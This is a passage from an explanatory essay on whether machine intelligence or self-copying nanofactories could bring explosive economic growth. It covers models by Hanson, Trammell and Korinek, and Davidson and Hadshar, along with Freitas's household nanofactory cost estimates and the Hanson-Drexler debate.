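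How fast machines take over jobs depends on how much the human advantage over them varies between jobs. Suppose jobs are ranked by that advantage, and it is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as one quarter of the way up. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years, if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. That growth rate already assumes much of the speed-up in growth. With output per person growing by 2 percent a year, his equation gives six years. If the human advantage differs by a factor of 100 instead of three, it gives about 16 years.

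This is why emulated minds matter so much to Hanson. An em copies a person's brain, so it should be about as good as people at most tasks, relative to its cost. In the landscape picture, most human jobs would then lie on a wide, flat plateau. Ems that were slightly too expensive would take almost none of these jobs, but a small further fall in their price would let them take nearly all.

The low cost of copying also makes a sudden change more likely. Hanson guesses in IEEE Spectrum that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers could train a few ems intensively and copy the best, so spreading a new skill would cost no more than spreading a software update. Firms that let sped-up ems make decisions would also have an advantage over firms run by human committees.

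Hanson doubts that the legal status of ems would change the economics much. They might be slaves, tenants who rent their bodies, or free minds in debt to whoever paid for their creation. In each case, competition would produce huge numbers of cheap workers unless governments enforced a ban everywhere. Most income would go to people who own land or the businesses that build and maintain the machines. He expects that even a small part of this wealth would let people live comfortably. But they would need to own some of it, and many people today own little besides their ability to work.

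The plateau argument is weaker for existing AI systems. They are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they may take much longer to match people at every task. The tasks that people still do better could hold back the whole economy if other tasks depend on them. But like ems, these systems can be copied cheaply, so Hanson's argument about the supply of workers doesn't require anyone to copy a brain.

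### Three reasons for faster growth, and a forecast from history

Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum gives three reasons why an economy of machine workers would grow faster:

- Factories can make a machine worker in much less time than it takes to raise and educate a person. He thinks this could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. When most workers are computers, the cost of making workers falls at that faster pace.
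- Faster growth means that people use more computers and spend more on improving them, and technologies that get more use and study tend to improve faster.

The working paper estimates the first at a factor of about two and the second at a factor of about five. The third corresponds to the version with learning, which gave no usable number.

The essay's doubling time of a week to a month comes from past 60-fold to 250-fold jumps in the growth rate, not from Hanson's model, which gives only a tenfold jump. The baseline formula would give a doubling time of one month only if computer prices halved about every five weeks.

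Hanson's forecasts from history also differ from each other. In the working paper, he cited the same historical research for a median prediction that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That range includes the model's 18 months, but the date has passed. In a 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek found no sign that growth was speeding up.

The essay estimates when the next jump in growth will come by counting doublings. The economy doubled nine times in the foraging era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so another transition looks overdue. If the right comparison is the 16 doublings of brain size before humans appeared, the transition should come around 2075. So few eras are weak evidence for a forecast, and the counts give no reason to think that machine intelligence would be the cause. The model gives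 a reason but doesn't predict the timing. It implies that if machines could do nearly all jobs while computing kept getting cheaper at its old pace, output could double every year or two.

### Automating production

Later economists have mostly asked what has to be true for the speed-up to last. Trammell and Korinek consider what happens when machines take over the production of goods and services and, separately, what happens when they take over research.

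In production, the important number is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. At present it is no higher than 1. Extra machines are therefore of limited use without extra people to work with them, and growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. If AI raised the elasticity above 1, capital could drive growth by itself. The simplest case is a machine that can fully replace a worker:

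Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L is a fixed number of workers, and B is output per worker. A is output per machine, which Trammell and Korinek interpret as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is one half and the owners reinvest 40 percent of output, the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year, before wear and tear, without any technical progress. If A also rises, growth keeps accelerating. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in both cases.

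This result is stronger than Hanson's, in which machine workers made no difference unless computers kept getting cheaper. The results differ because Hanson's exponents left 23 percent of output dependent on an input in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources, the most obvious candidate for such an input, below 5 percent. Even with that limit on growth, they find that full automation would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

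Resources could limit growth more severely if they proved very hard to replace. Trammell and Korinek think this unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use.

Growth in this model comes from machines that make more machines, and intelligence matters because it lets them do so without people, so the result is relevant to nanofactories too. Trammell and Korinek consider machines that can replace labour in making capital goods but not consumer goods. The stock of machines could grow explosively, but labour would still limit growth in consumption if consumer goods needed workers who were hard to replace.

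Building on Hanson's model, Trammell and Korinek show that ordinary growth raises wages until even expensive machine workers are worth building. If engineers can make such machines at a fixed cost, however high, the switch to machine workers comes eventually.

They are less sure than Hanson that wages would fall. When machines are good but imperfect substitutes, people still have a comparative advantage in some work, and a huge stock of machines makes that work more valuable. If resources earn 5 percent of income and all technical progress goes into better machines, wages rise in their formula unless the elasticity of substitution is above about 20. Wages fall towards zero in the case Hanson modelled, where machines are perfect substitutes and resources are limited.

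### Automating research

Machines that only did research would have a less certain effect on growth. Trammell and Korinek use a standard model of invention:

growth rate of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

The exponent λ measures the gain from adding researchers. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

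If machines do the research, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more machine researchers. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on the ratio λ ÷ β. With a fixed human population, growth fades if the ratio is below 1, continues steadily if it equals 1, and accelerates without limit if it is above 1. Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of the ratio.

| Field | Estimate of λ ÷ β |
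|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 |
| Whole economy, allowing for lower average ability as more people become researchers | about 3/5 |
| AI software | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

So if research in general behaves as it has in the past, automating it would not produce explosive growth unless production were automated too. The figures for software and semiconductors are high enough for automated research alone to produce it, but the semiconductor figure assumes that the industry got no help from progress elsewhere.

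Automated research could still bring a large temporary speed-up. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has been doubling every ten months. The virtual researchers might also work out how to automate the rest of the economy. Once machines can replace workers in both production and research, growth accelerates in this model even if λ ÷ β is low.

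Some theories of invention are less favourable to this argument. If experiments have to happen in sequence, a million extra researchers may not help much. And if every invention becomes obsolete almost immediately, companies can't earn enough from inventions to pay for them.

### AI that improves AI

Two papers from autumn 2026 apply this kind of model to AI research. Both examine whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing hardware.

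Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop with three links: research makes AI algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce better models with the same computing power, and better models add to the research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of the three links, and progress keeps accelerating only if that product is above 1.

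The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a doubling of research effort goes with a doubling of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

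The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive after the company's models gained 16 points. That is a compounded gain of 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated it. They also think the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

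Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does with a given amount of computing, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Neither is enough alone, because greater efficiency still leaves research limited by the tasks that only people can do, while greater capability spreads the same computers over more tasks.

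Both kinds of progress must have a return above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli calculates a return of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Doubling cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling.

He measures capability by the length of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. After adjusting for the contribution of extra computing and for how much tasks depend on each other, he gets a return of 3.45.

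Both numbers are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of weak published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases, so it is the more likely obstacle. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of it could stop the loop even if both conditions held.

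The two papers are compatible, because the loop could be too weak now and strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong it has been while people still did much of the research. Tadepalli asks how strong it would eventually be if recent trends continued and AI took over nearly all of the research.

Even a strong feedback loop would not necessarily transform economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Computers can easily check work in algorithm design, mathematics and much of programming, so AI could improve quickly in these fields but slowly at messier work. Economic growth would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept producing broad abilities at close to the present rate. Hanson's original condition, that machines can do most of the jobs people are paid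 for, would therefore still have to be met.

More capable AI also raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on work by Tom Davidson and others, show that this economic loop could produce a lasting acceleration even if the research loop were too weak to do so alone. Its strength depends on how much output rises when AI improves, and they found little direct evidence of the size of this effect.

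## The argument that self-copying factories would transform growth

Trammell and Korinek found that growth would speed up dramatically once machines could make more machines without human help. Advocates of molecular manufacturing expect nanofactories to do this, a possibility that a calculation from manufacturing's share of GDP leaves out. The most prominent advocates are Drexler, Hall and Robert Freitas, Hall's colleague at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. They seldom forecast GDP. Most of their figures describe how fast and how cheaply nanofactories could make things, and estimating economic growth from those figures takes several more assumptions.

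### Why small machines could work fast

If two machine parts move at the same speed and one is a millionth as long as the other, the smaller part finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time because it has a millionth as far to travel. *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, an overview from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, therefore puts motions at the nanometre scale at a million times the speed of comparable motions at human scale. Smaller rotors can also turn much faster before stress tears them apart. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology’s spring* (2022) cites a motor in Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems* that would turn 48 billion times a minute.

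Growth depends on how long a machine takes to process its own weight in material. If an engineer shrinks a machine to a tenth of its length in every direction, the machine and the parts it handles each weigh a thousandth as much, but it handles parts ten times as often. A thousand of these small machines weigh the same as the original and process ten times as much material in the same time. If this continues down to the scale of molecules, a factory could process its own weight in hours. Hall expects a one-kilogram nanofactory to make a kilogram of product an hour, using about a kilowatt of power.

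Such a factory would need an enormous number of parts. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) describes one that combines many small fabricators and concludes that the design should be able to duplicate itself. Phoenix calculates that a single fabricator adding a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Making a gram in an hour would take about 14 trillion fabricators. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so fabricators would have to build other fabricators.

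A self-copying factory does not require every machine in it to be able to copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a design that Hall published in 1999, in which specialist machines together make and assemble every component of the system, although none could copy itself alone.

### How copying makes capital grow exponentially

Hall supposes that a nanofactory copies itself in a day and that every copy does the same. There would be 128 nanofactories after a week and a quarter of a billion after four weeks. After five weeks there would be about four for every person on Earth, if energy and raw materials were sufficient.

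In another of Hall's examples, the doubling time is four hours, enough for a nanofactory to make a second nanofactory, a human-sized robot and a good deal of infrastructure. He says this would yield a billion robots in a week, but a billion takes only thirty doublings, or five days, and a full week would yield more than four trillion. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, puts humanity's power use at roughly 10 terawatts. Four trillion one-kilogram nanofactories, at a kilowatt each, would use some 400 times as much. Freitas also estimates that the planet can absorb the waste heat of only about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person. On Earth, then, the number of nanofactories could grow at these rates for a few weeks at most.

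Still, nanofactories that copied themselves this fast could make other goods nearly all the time. Ignoring wear, the doubling time is the copying time divided by the share of output used for copies. If copying takes a day and owners use 1 percent of output for it, the number of factories doubles in 100 days.

The argument does not depend on atomic precision. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes an "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre across and weighing about 50 kilograms, full of robot arms and automated machine tools. Hanson thinks ordinary factories are already fast enough. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the number of workers grows much more slowly. If he is right, the supply of workers is what limits growth, and a factory that copies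 itself in a day would not remove that limit. Hall's four-hour example gets around this by having the nanofactories make robots as well, but the robots would then need software good enough to replace the workers.

### Hanson's five scenarios

Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* separates the assumptions behind the most radical forecasts. Each scenario keeps the assumptions of the earlier ones and adds another. Hanson considers the earlier scenarios more likely and the later ones more consequential.

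| Scenario | What it adds | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want | Particular new products, such as smaller computers and sensors |
| General plants | General-purpose plants displace most specialised ones | Cheaper design and retooling, more variety, faster changes of product |
| Local production | Small automated plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Very little spending on factory labour or on transporting goods |
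| Over-capacity | The plants are so fast and cheap that they usually stand idle | Capital costs near zero for most goods |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A large and sudden cost advantage for whoever does it first |

The case for general plants rests on an analogy with computers. General-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors, even though the specialised devices were faster and used fewer transistors and less energy. Mass production made the general-purpose computers cheap, and writing a program was easier than designing a new device. General plants would likewise have to save enough on design and retooling to make up for being slower and less efficient.

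Local production probably reduces costs the most. It requires almost complete automation, including diagnosing and repairing faults, so it removes most factory wages as well as freight. In his 2000 calculation, Hanson had removed only the cost of machines and buildings. Customers would still pay for energy, materials, waste disposal, plant rental, marketing, regulation and design. Hanson suggests that companies might charge customers most of their income for lifestyle packages covering a wide range of designs for clothes, furniture, food and cars.

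With over-capacity, most consumer goods would resemble software and music, where nearly all the cost comes before the first copy. Self-reproduction hardly changes these costs, but it is one possible way to reach over-capacity, perhaps soon. Hanson says the leader's advantage would depend on how expensive goods had been just before. How suddenly it came would depend on the copying time, the leader's head start, and whether anyone had designed products for the new factories to make.

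Excess capacity also limits exponential growth. A household whose nanofactory sits idle most of the day has little reason to make another. The number of factories would level off when people ran out of things they wanted to make, which could happen long before energy or materials ran short.

### Growth at the speed of Moore's law

*What Foresight is about*, an unsigned blog post from the Foresight Institute, says that the technologies behind earlier changes in growth, such as fire, agriculture and machine tools, were all self-reproducing, and that nanofactories would be the next. If a nanofactory could copy itself in a year and a half, the post argues, the physical economy could grow as fast as computing has under Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every year and a half to two years.

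The post puts such growth at 70 to 100 percent a year, but doubling every 18 months is 59 percent a year. Growth of 70 to 100 percent means doubling every 12 to 16 months. The higher range comes from a passage about computers and AI that the post quotes. The passage extrapolates from earlier speed-ups of about 250-fold and 60-fold to a next one of 15-fold, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one, but it describes this reasoning as a shot in the dark.

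Hall has a better argument for a rate of this order. *E. coli* bacteria, which are atomically precise machines of a kind, double in 20 minutes, but he does not expect an economy to do so. A faster motor does not speed up a whole industrial system, because some other part usually can't use the extra output. Moore's law already operates with existing technology, so he thinks its pace probably reflects most of the bottlenecks that a growing capital stock would meet.

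The comparison is loose because Moore's law describes better chips, not a larger quantity of chips and buildings. Chipmakers are also a small part of the economy and can buy what they need from the rest of it, whereas an entire economy growing at that rate would have to expand all its own supplies. And if a nanofactory could copy itself in a day, an 18-month doubling time would use less than 0.2 percent of its output. So the 18-month figure depends little on nanofactories and is a guess about how fast everything else could keep up, including designs, energy, land, permits and demand.

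Self-reproduction has a mixed record of speeding up growth. Crops have always reproduced themselves, and a farmer can harvest many grains from each one sown, yet output in the farming era doubled only about every 900 years, according to Hanson's essay in IEEE Spectrum. Machine tools have been making machine tools since the Industrial Revolution, and the industrial economy still takes about 15 years to double. Self-reproduction may well be necessary for a jump in growth, but the new growth rate seems to depend on whatever is slowest to multiply, which for farmers was largely land.

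The Foresight Institute post also describes a scenario with 10 billion times as much machinery by 2100 if nanotechnology takes off in 2050. That is 33 doublings in 50 years, or one every 18 months, though this measures machinery rather than GDP. The post places most of this machinery in space, where it would have to be if Freitas is even roughly right about waste heat.

### Rebuilding America in a week

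Hall has published much faster figures for what finished nanofactories could physically do. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he says that he and Freitas independently estimated that mature nanotechnology would take about a week to replace the entire US capital stock, meaning every building, factory, road, bridge and vehicle. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, repeats the estimate and adds that such speed would dramatically lower the price of every physical product.

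The one-week figure depends mainly on how quickly a nanofactory can copy itself. *Book Review*, an online review of Hall's book, quotes him as saying that "a fairly conservative nanofactory design reproduces itself in an hour". At that speed, one kilogram of nanofactory could become about a billion tonnes in 40 hours. Those nanofactories could then make a billion tonnes of other things every hour for the remaining five days.

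That should be plenty of manufacturing capacity, but other parts of the work could take longer than a week. At Hall's figure of a kilowatt per kilogram, the nanofactories would draw about 1,000 terawatts, or 100 times Freitas's figure for humanity's energy use. The estimate also assumes that raw materials are available wherever builders need them, every design is finished, and robots can do the construction work. It allows no time for clearing old buildings or getting permission for new ones.

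Works in Progress converted the estimate into dollars, valuing the capital stock at roughly $80 trillion and ignoring compounding. Producing that much capital every week comes to about $4 quadrillion a year, around 160 times US GDP at the time.

This conversion is not a forecast of GDP, because it values what nanofactories could produce at prices that would hold only without them. The buildings would no longer be worth $80 trillion if anyone could replace them in a week, and nobody would buy a new set of roads and buildings every week. According to the article, people probably would not rebuild to the same specifications.

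Hall has also described a process faster than exponential growth. In the Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories*, he argues that two nanofactories should make one that is twice as large and complex, rather than two more like themselves. Its more specialised production lines would take less time to build the next generation. If the first doubling took ten days and each later one took 90 percent as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 100 days. Hall calls this "Zeno's Factory". He guesses that anyone with a nanofactory as complex as the proposed desktop models would be within a month of replacing the Earth's entire infrastructure.

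He names several limits, including resources and the speed of light, but considers the supply of designs the most important. Unlike simple copying, which needs one good design, Zeno's Factory needs a new and more complicated one for every generation, in less and less time.

### A nanofactory in every home

Freitas analyzed the economics of a more modest machine in much more detail. He asked whether household nanofactories would cause deflation if nearly every home in a rich country bought one over 20 years. His nanofactory weighs 10 kilograms, costs $4,400 and lasts ten years. It makes a kilogram of goods an hour and runs half the time, so it produces about 44,000 kilograms over its lifetime.

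Goods would cost about $1 a kilogram to make:

- Feedstock gas, such as propane or acetylene, costs 70 cents.
- Taxes, licences, financing and other intangible costs come to 20 cents.
- The nanofactory itself adds 10 cents.

Bread and meat cost $3 to $5 a kilogram at the time, a good pair of shoes about $100 and a good laptop about $1,000. Freitas assumed that nondurable goods such as food would become five times cheaper on average, and durable goods such as appliances and cars 100 times cheaper. Food prices would fall less because farming already relies on self-replicating biological machinery. He cites aluminium as a precedent, since its price fell from $16 a pound in 1884 to 19 cents in 1914 after the discovery of a cheap electrolytic process.

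By his figures, a family of four needs about 1,600 kilograms of nondurables a year. The nanofactory could make another 2,800 kilograms, enough for 14 lightweight cars of 200 kilograms each. So one nanofactory per household would be enough, and most families would be close to Hanson's over-capacity scenario.

Owners could not use these nanofactories to make more nanofactories. Freitas assumes that manufacturers would block that function because it would destroy their market, and that governments would fear what people might make with uncontrolled machines. A manufacturer could still use nanofactories to build more, perhaps for $10 each, and the rest of the $4,400 would cover expenses such as marketing, insurance and service, plus profit. Letting households make their own would save them at most 10 cents per kilogram of goods. In this scenario, self-copying affects how quickly nanofactories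 spread but has little effect on the price of what they make.

Freitas concludes that if service prices keep rising by 4 percent a year, overall inflation would fall only from 4 percent to 1.4 percent for 20 years and then return to 4 percent. Services would grow from 58.2 percent of consumer spending to 95.5 percent, for the reason Baumol gave.

The same figures show how much richer nanofactories would make consumers. The table gives the cost of everything Americans consumed in 2005, at 2005 prices and at prices 20 years later. Without nanofactories, all prices are assumed to rise by 4 percent a year.

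| Spending, $ billion | 2005 | After 20 years, no nanofactories | After 20 years, with nanofactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 5,160 | 11,306 | 11,306 |
| Nondurable goods | 2,567 | 5,624 | 513 |
| Durable goods | 1,130 | 2,476 | 11 |
| Total | 8,857 | 19,406 | 11,830 |

Nanofactories make the basket 39 percent cheaper than it otherwise would be, so the same income buys about 64 percent more. Spread over 20 years, that is an extra 2.5 percent a year. If households adopted nanofactories in ten years instead of 20, the gain would be about 61 percent, or 4.9 percent a year. Either increase would be extraordinary for a rich country, but both are one-time gains in the level of income, and neither comes near the 30 percent a year that Davidson calls explosive growth.

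The calculation assumes that people keep buying the same quantities. They would buy more of the goods that had become cheap, and might buy things that do not exist now, so the true gain could be considerably larger. Lowering the prices of the existing goods further would add little, because even if those goods were free, purchasing power would rise by 72 percent instead of 64.

Freitas's employment figures imply a gain of similar size. He puts about 40 percent of jobs in developed economies in manufacturing, agriculture and trade. If all those workers moved into services and were as productive as existing service workers, service output would rise by two thirds. Retraining them would take time, and Freitas expects many to face stagnant wages or unemployment first. He also notes that affluent people might demand higher pay to keep working, which would make services more expensive.

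Some costs might not fall as far as he assumed. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter from a book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, predicts that safer products and fewer factory workers would reduce liability and injury costs. But it says legal and insurance costs can rise or fall regardless of the engineering, and does not try to estimate them.

Freitas mentions in passing a possibility that would change the result far more than any of this. Nanofactories could make robots, and if robots with AI provided most services, the cost of services would fall as much as the cost of durable goods. If it fell to a hundredth of its 2005 level, the whole basket would cost $576 billion instead of $19,406 billion, and the same money would buy about 34 times as much, though people who lived on wages might have less to spend. Freitas leaves open whether customers would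 accept service from robots and what legal status the robots would have. The difference between 64 percent and 34-fold comes entirely from replacing human work in services, which nanofactories could not do without machine intelligence.

### The exchange over *Radical Abundance*

Hanson and Drexler debated these claims in 2013, after Drexler published his book *Radical Abundance*. In the Overcoming Bias post *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson called Drexler one of his heroes and accepted nearly all of his engineering. He agreed that physical law allows manufacturing far beyond today's, which would probably reduce waste, the demand for rare elements and long-distance trade. Factories would be not much larger than their products. They would work and retool much faster, cost less to set up, and usually make an extra unit for little more than the cost of energy, cooling and raw materials.

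He also wrote that a sudden arrival of advanced nanotechnology would vastly increase income per person, at least until population caught up. In 2000 he had calculated a gain of only one year's growth, but he was now considering the full set of abilities that Drexler describes.

Hanson disputed that the change would be sudden. He argued that Drexler had shown where the technology could end up, but not how fast anyone would get there. Similarly, the fact that modern jets can circle the world quickly did not mean that the first country with any industry could conquer it. Drexler's engineering would be consistent with a few more centuries of growth at today's pace, or even with much slower technical progress over millennia, with most people living at subsistence.

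Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology, with no sign of acceleration. He guessed that the rest would take one to three centuries. At a steady pace, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years. He asked experts for better estimates.

He also objected to the idea that people would feel they had enough. He read Drexler as saying that abundance would leave people little reason to care about income differences or fight over resources. He said most economists gave up long ago on the idea that people stop wanting more. This also matters for growth, because demand for more and better things would keep an economy growing after the first gains.

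In a reply that Hanson published on Overcoming Bias three weeks later, Drexler denied having made that claim about human desires. He said he had been writing about the vital interests of nations, which might stop competing for resources that were no longer scarce. He added that he knew people also want positional goods, whose value depends on having more than others do.

Drexler argued that Hanson was extrapolating the pace of progress from the wrong field. Most research funded as nanotechnology had been materials science, and he said that using it to forecast molecular manufacturing was like using catapults to forecast passenger aircraft. He considered progress in the molecular sciences more relevant. Since his first book, the largest three-dimensional structures scientists could make with atomic precision had grown from hundreds of atoms to many millions. He thought the barriers to faster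 progress were largely conceptual and institutional. He also said he was describing what could happen, not predicting when.

Drexler was right that the label is misleading, but his measure does not settle the dispute. If "hundreds" means 500 atoms and "many millions" means 10 million, the size of these structures doubled about every two years. At that rate it would take about another century to reach a single gram, which is within Hanson's range. Drexler expects progress to accelerate because each generation of tools would help make the next, so the forecast depends on when that acceleration begins.

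Hanson accepted the point about nations, although he found it hard to imagine governments not caring about resources if their citizens still did. He also granted that Drexler had not insisted that nanotechnology would come soon. But he maintained that the book's social analysis relied throughout on nanotechnology arriving suddenly and gave little reason to expect that it would. The main reason he found was that people could send new designs around the world as digital files. He replied that people can already do that with novels, music and software, but novels and music have not rapidly improved, and software has probably done so because of better hardware.

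Hall's claims for finished nanofactories are as bold as anyone's, but he partly agrees with Hanson about how they would be developed. In his post for the Foresight Institute, he sees no reason to expect a sudden jump in what 3D printers can do, and expects them to improve steadily until people start calling them nanofactories. Billion-dollar plants would be able to make nanofactories long before tabletop machines could, because specialised equipment is cheaper and faster at every stage of production. If so, ordinary manufacturing could become very cheap over many years before any machine could copy itself in a day, and the arrival of such a machine would then bring a smaller gain than it would in today's economy.

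Hanson's point about digital files also fits the advocates' cost estimates. According to the Foresight Institute overview, materials and energy for most products would cost tens of cents a kilogram, and the stock of capital would double in days or less. Product design might then be the most significant cost. Someone still has to come up with a good design before a nanofactory can copy it as often as its owner likes.

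## The argument that each technology would bring the other

Nanofactories would need a steady supply of designs, and machine intelligence could produce them. Machine intelligence needs a great deal of computing power, and nanofactories could make computers very cheaply. Whichever technology came first might therefore soon bring the other, in which case the two would not be entirely separate alternatives.

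### From AI to nanotechnology in three stages

The most detailed version of this view puts nanotechnology at the end of a process that AI begins. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this loop to start later than AI's self-improvement and to run more slowly. A company that trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but even perfect robots would take years to build in the millions. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

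In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors and advising each one in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so better advice might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better management might triple it. Office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

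This is a one-time gain in the level of output, so it has no doubling time, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Top firms are productive partly because of their workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the gain twice. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* relayed David Manheim's objection that the underlying studies assume a normal distribution of ability. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, the gain from copying their methods could be larger.

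In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and their factories together make every part they need. Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling time at about a year, an estimate they reach in two ways.

1. They compare what factories produce with what the factories are worth. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (Davidson and Hadshar write billions, evidently by mistake.) If all that output consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Robots would also work nights, and better management might cut the time by a factor of two to four.
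2. They ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched a very good worker would do six times as much, worth $240,000, and might cost $100,000 to build. That gives five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, because robots would eventually have to build new factories instead of renting old ones, and building in a hurry is expensive. Cheap AI labour in robot-making then brings it back to a year or less.

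They trust the first method more. Their summaries vary from about a year in the main text to "a few years" in an appendix. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

The doubling time would then shrink, because the cost of making something usually falls as manufacturers make more of it. If a robot costs half as much, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar judge from data on other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the cost to halve. If it takes three doublings and the doubling time starts at a year, the doubling time would fall to six months after three years and to three months a year and a half later, and it would approach zero after about six years. Hall's "Zeno's Factory" uses the same arithmetic, and here too the doubling time can't keep shrinking forever.

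Nanotechnology is the third stage. Once engineers could not build large machines any faster, they would turn to smaller, quicker ones. Davidson and Hadshar guess the final doubling time by looking at living things. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to rebuild an economy. A pair of fruit flies can become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

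*The Industrial Explosion* called this an upper limit on speed until a commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. One author agreed that the term was wrong. He added that fruit flies can't rebuild an economy, so the real limit could be lower or higher than their speed.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth has enough energy for costs to fall that far. About 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. If robots used 5 percent of it and each ran on 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, or about 12,000 per person. Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, so production could grow a billionfold before energy ran short. They worry less about raw materials, because a capable machine can consist mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as the human body does. The result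 depends on how quickly robot-makers learn.

| Growth in production that cuts the doubling time tenfold | Doubling time after billionfold growth |
|---|---|
| 100,000-fold | A few days |
| 1,000-fold | A few hours |
| 10-fold | Less than a second |

The last row is absurd, which shows how unreliable a billionfold extrapolation is. The calculation also covers only robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower learning in other kinds of capital, such as factories and infrastructure, could hold back the whole system.

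They explain why people would want ever smaller machines, but not how engineers would get from robots to nanofactories. The usual answer is that AI would do the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI researchers would probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would be enough, even allowing for slow experiments, and they expect at least a ten-billion-fold increase. In 2013 Hanson guessed that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away. At a century of progress per decade, that becomes one to three decades. It could take longer, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and engineers would need experiments to perfect a nanofactory.

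AI could also bring nanotechnology sooner. Several commenters asked why there should be a robot stage if AI could invent nanotechnology directly, and the author who replied granted some chance of skipping it. The research note assumes AI at the level of top human experts, and skipping the robot stage is more plausible if AI becomes much more capable than that.

### How fast robots could multiply without nanotechnology

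The year-long doubling time matters most for comparing the two technologies, because it requires no nanofactories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reaches a similar figure with much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. He assumes that machines do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

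His longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time. The figures here are for factories that run day and night except for normal maintenance.

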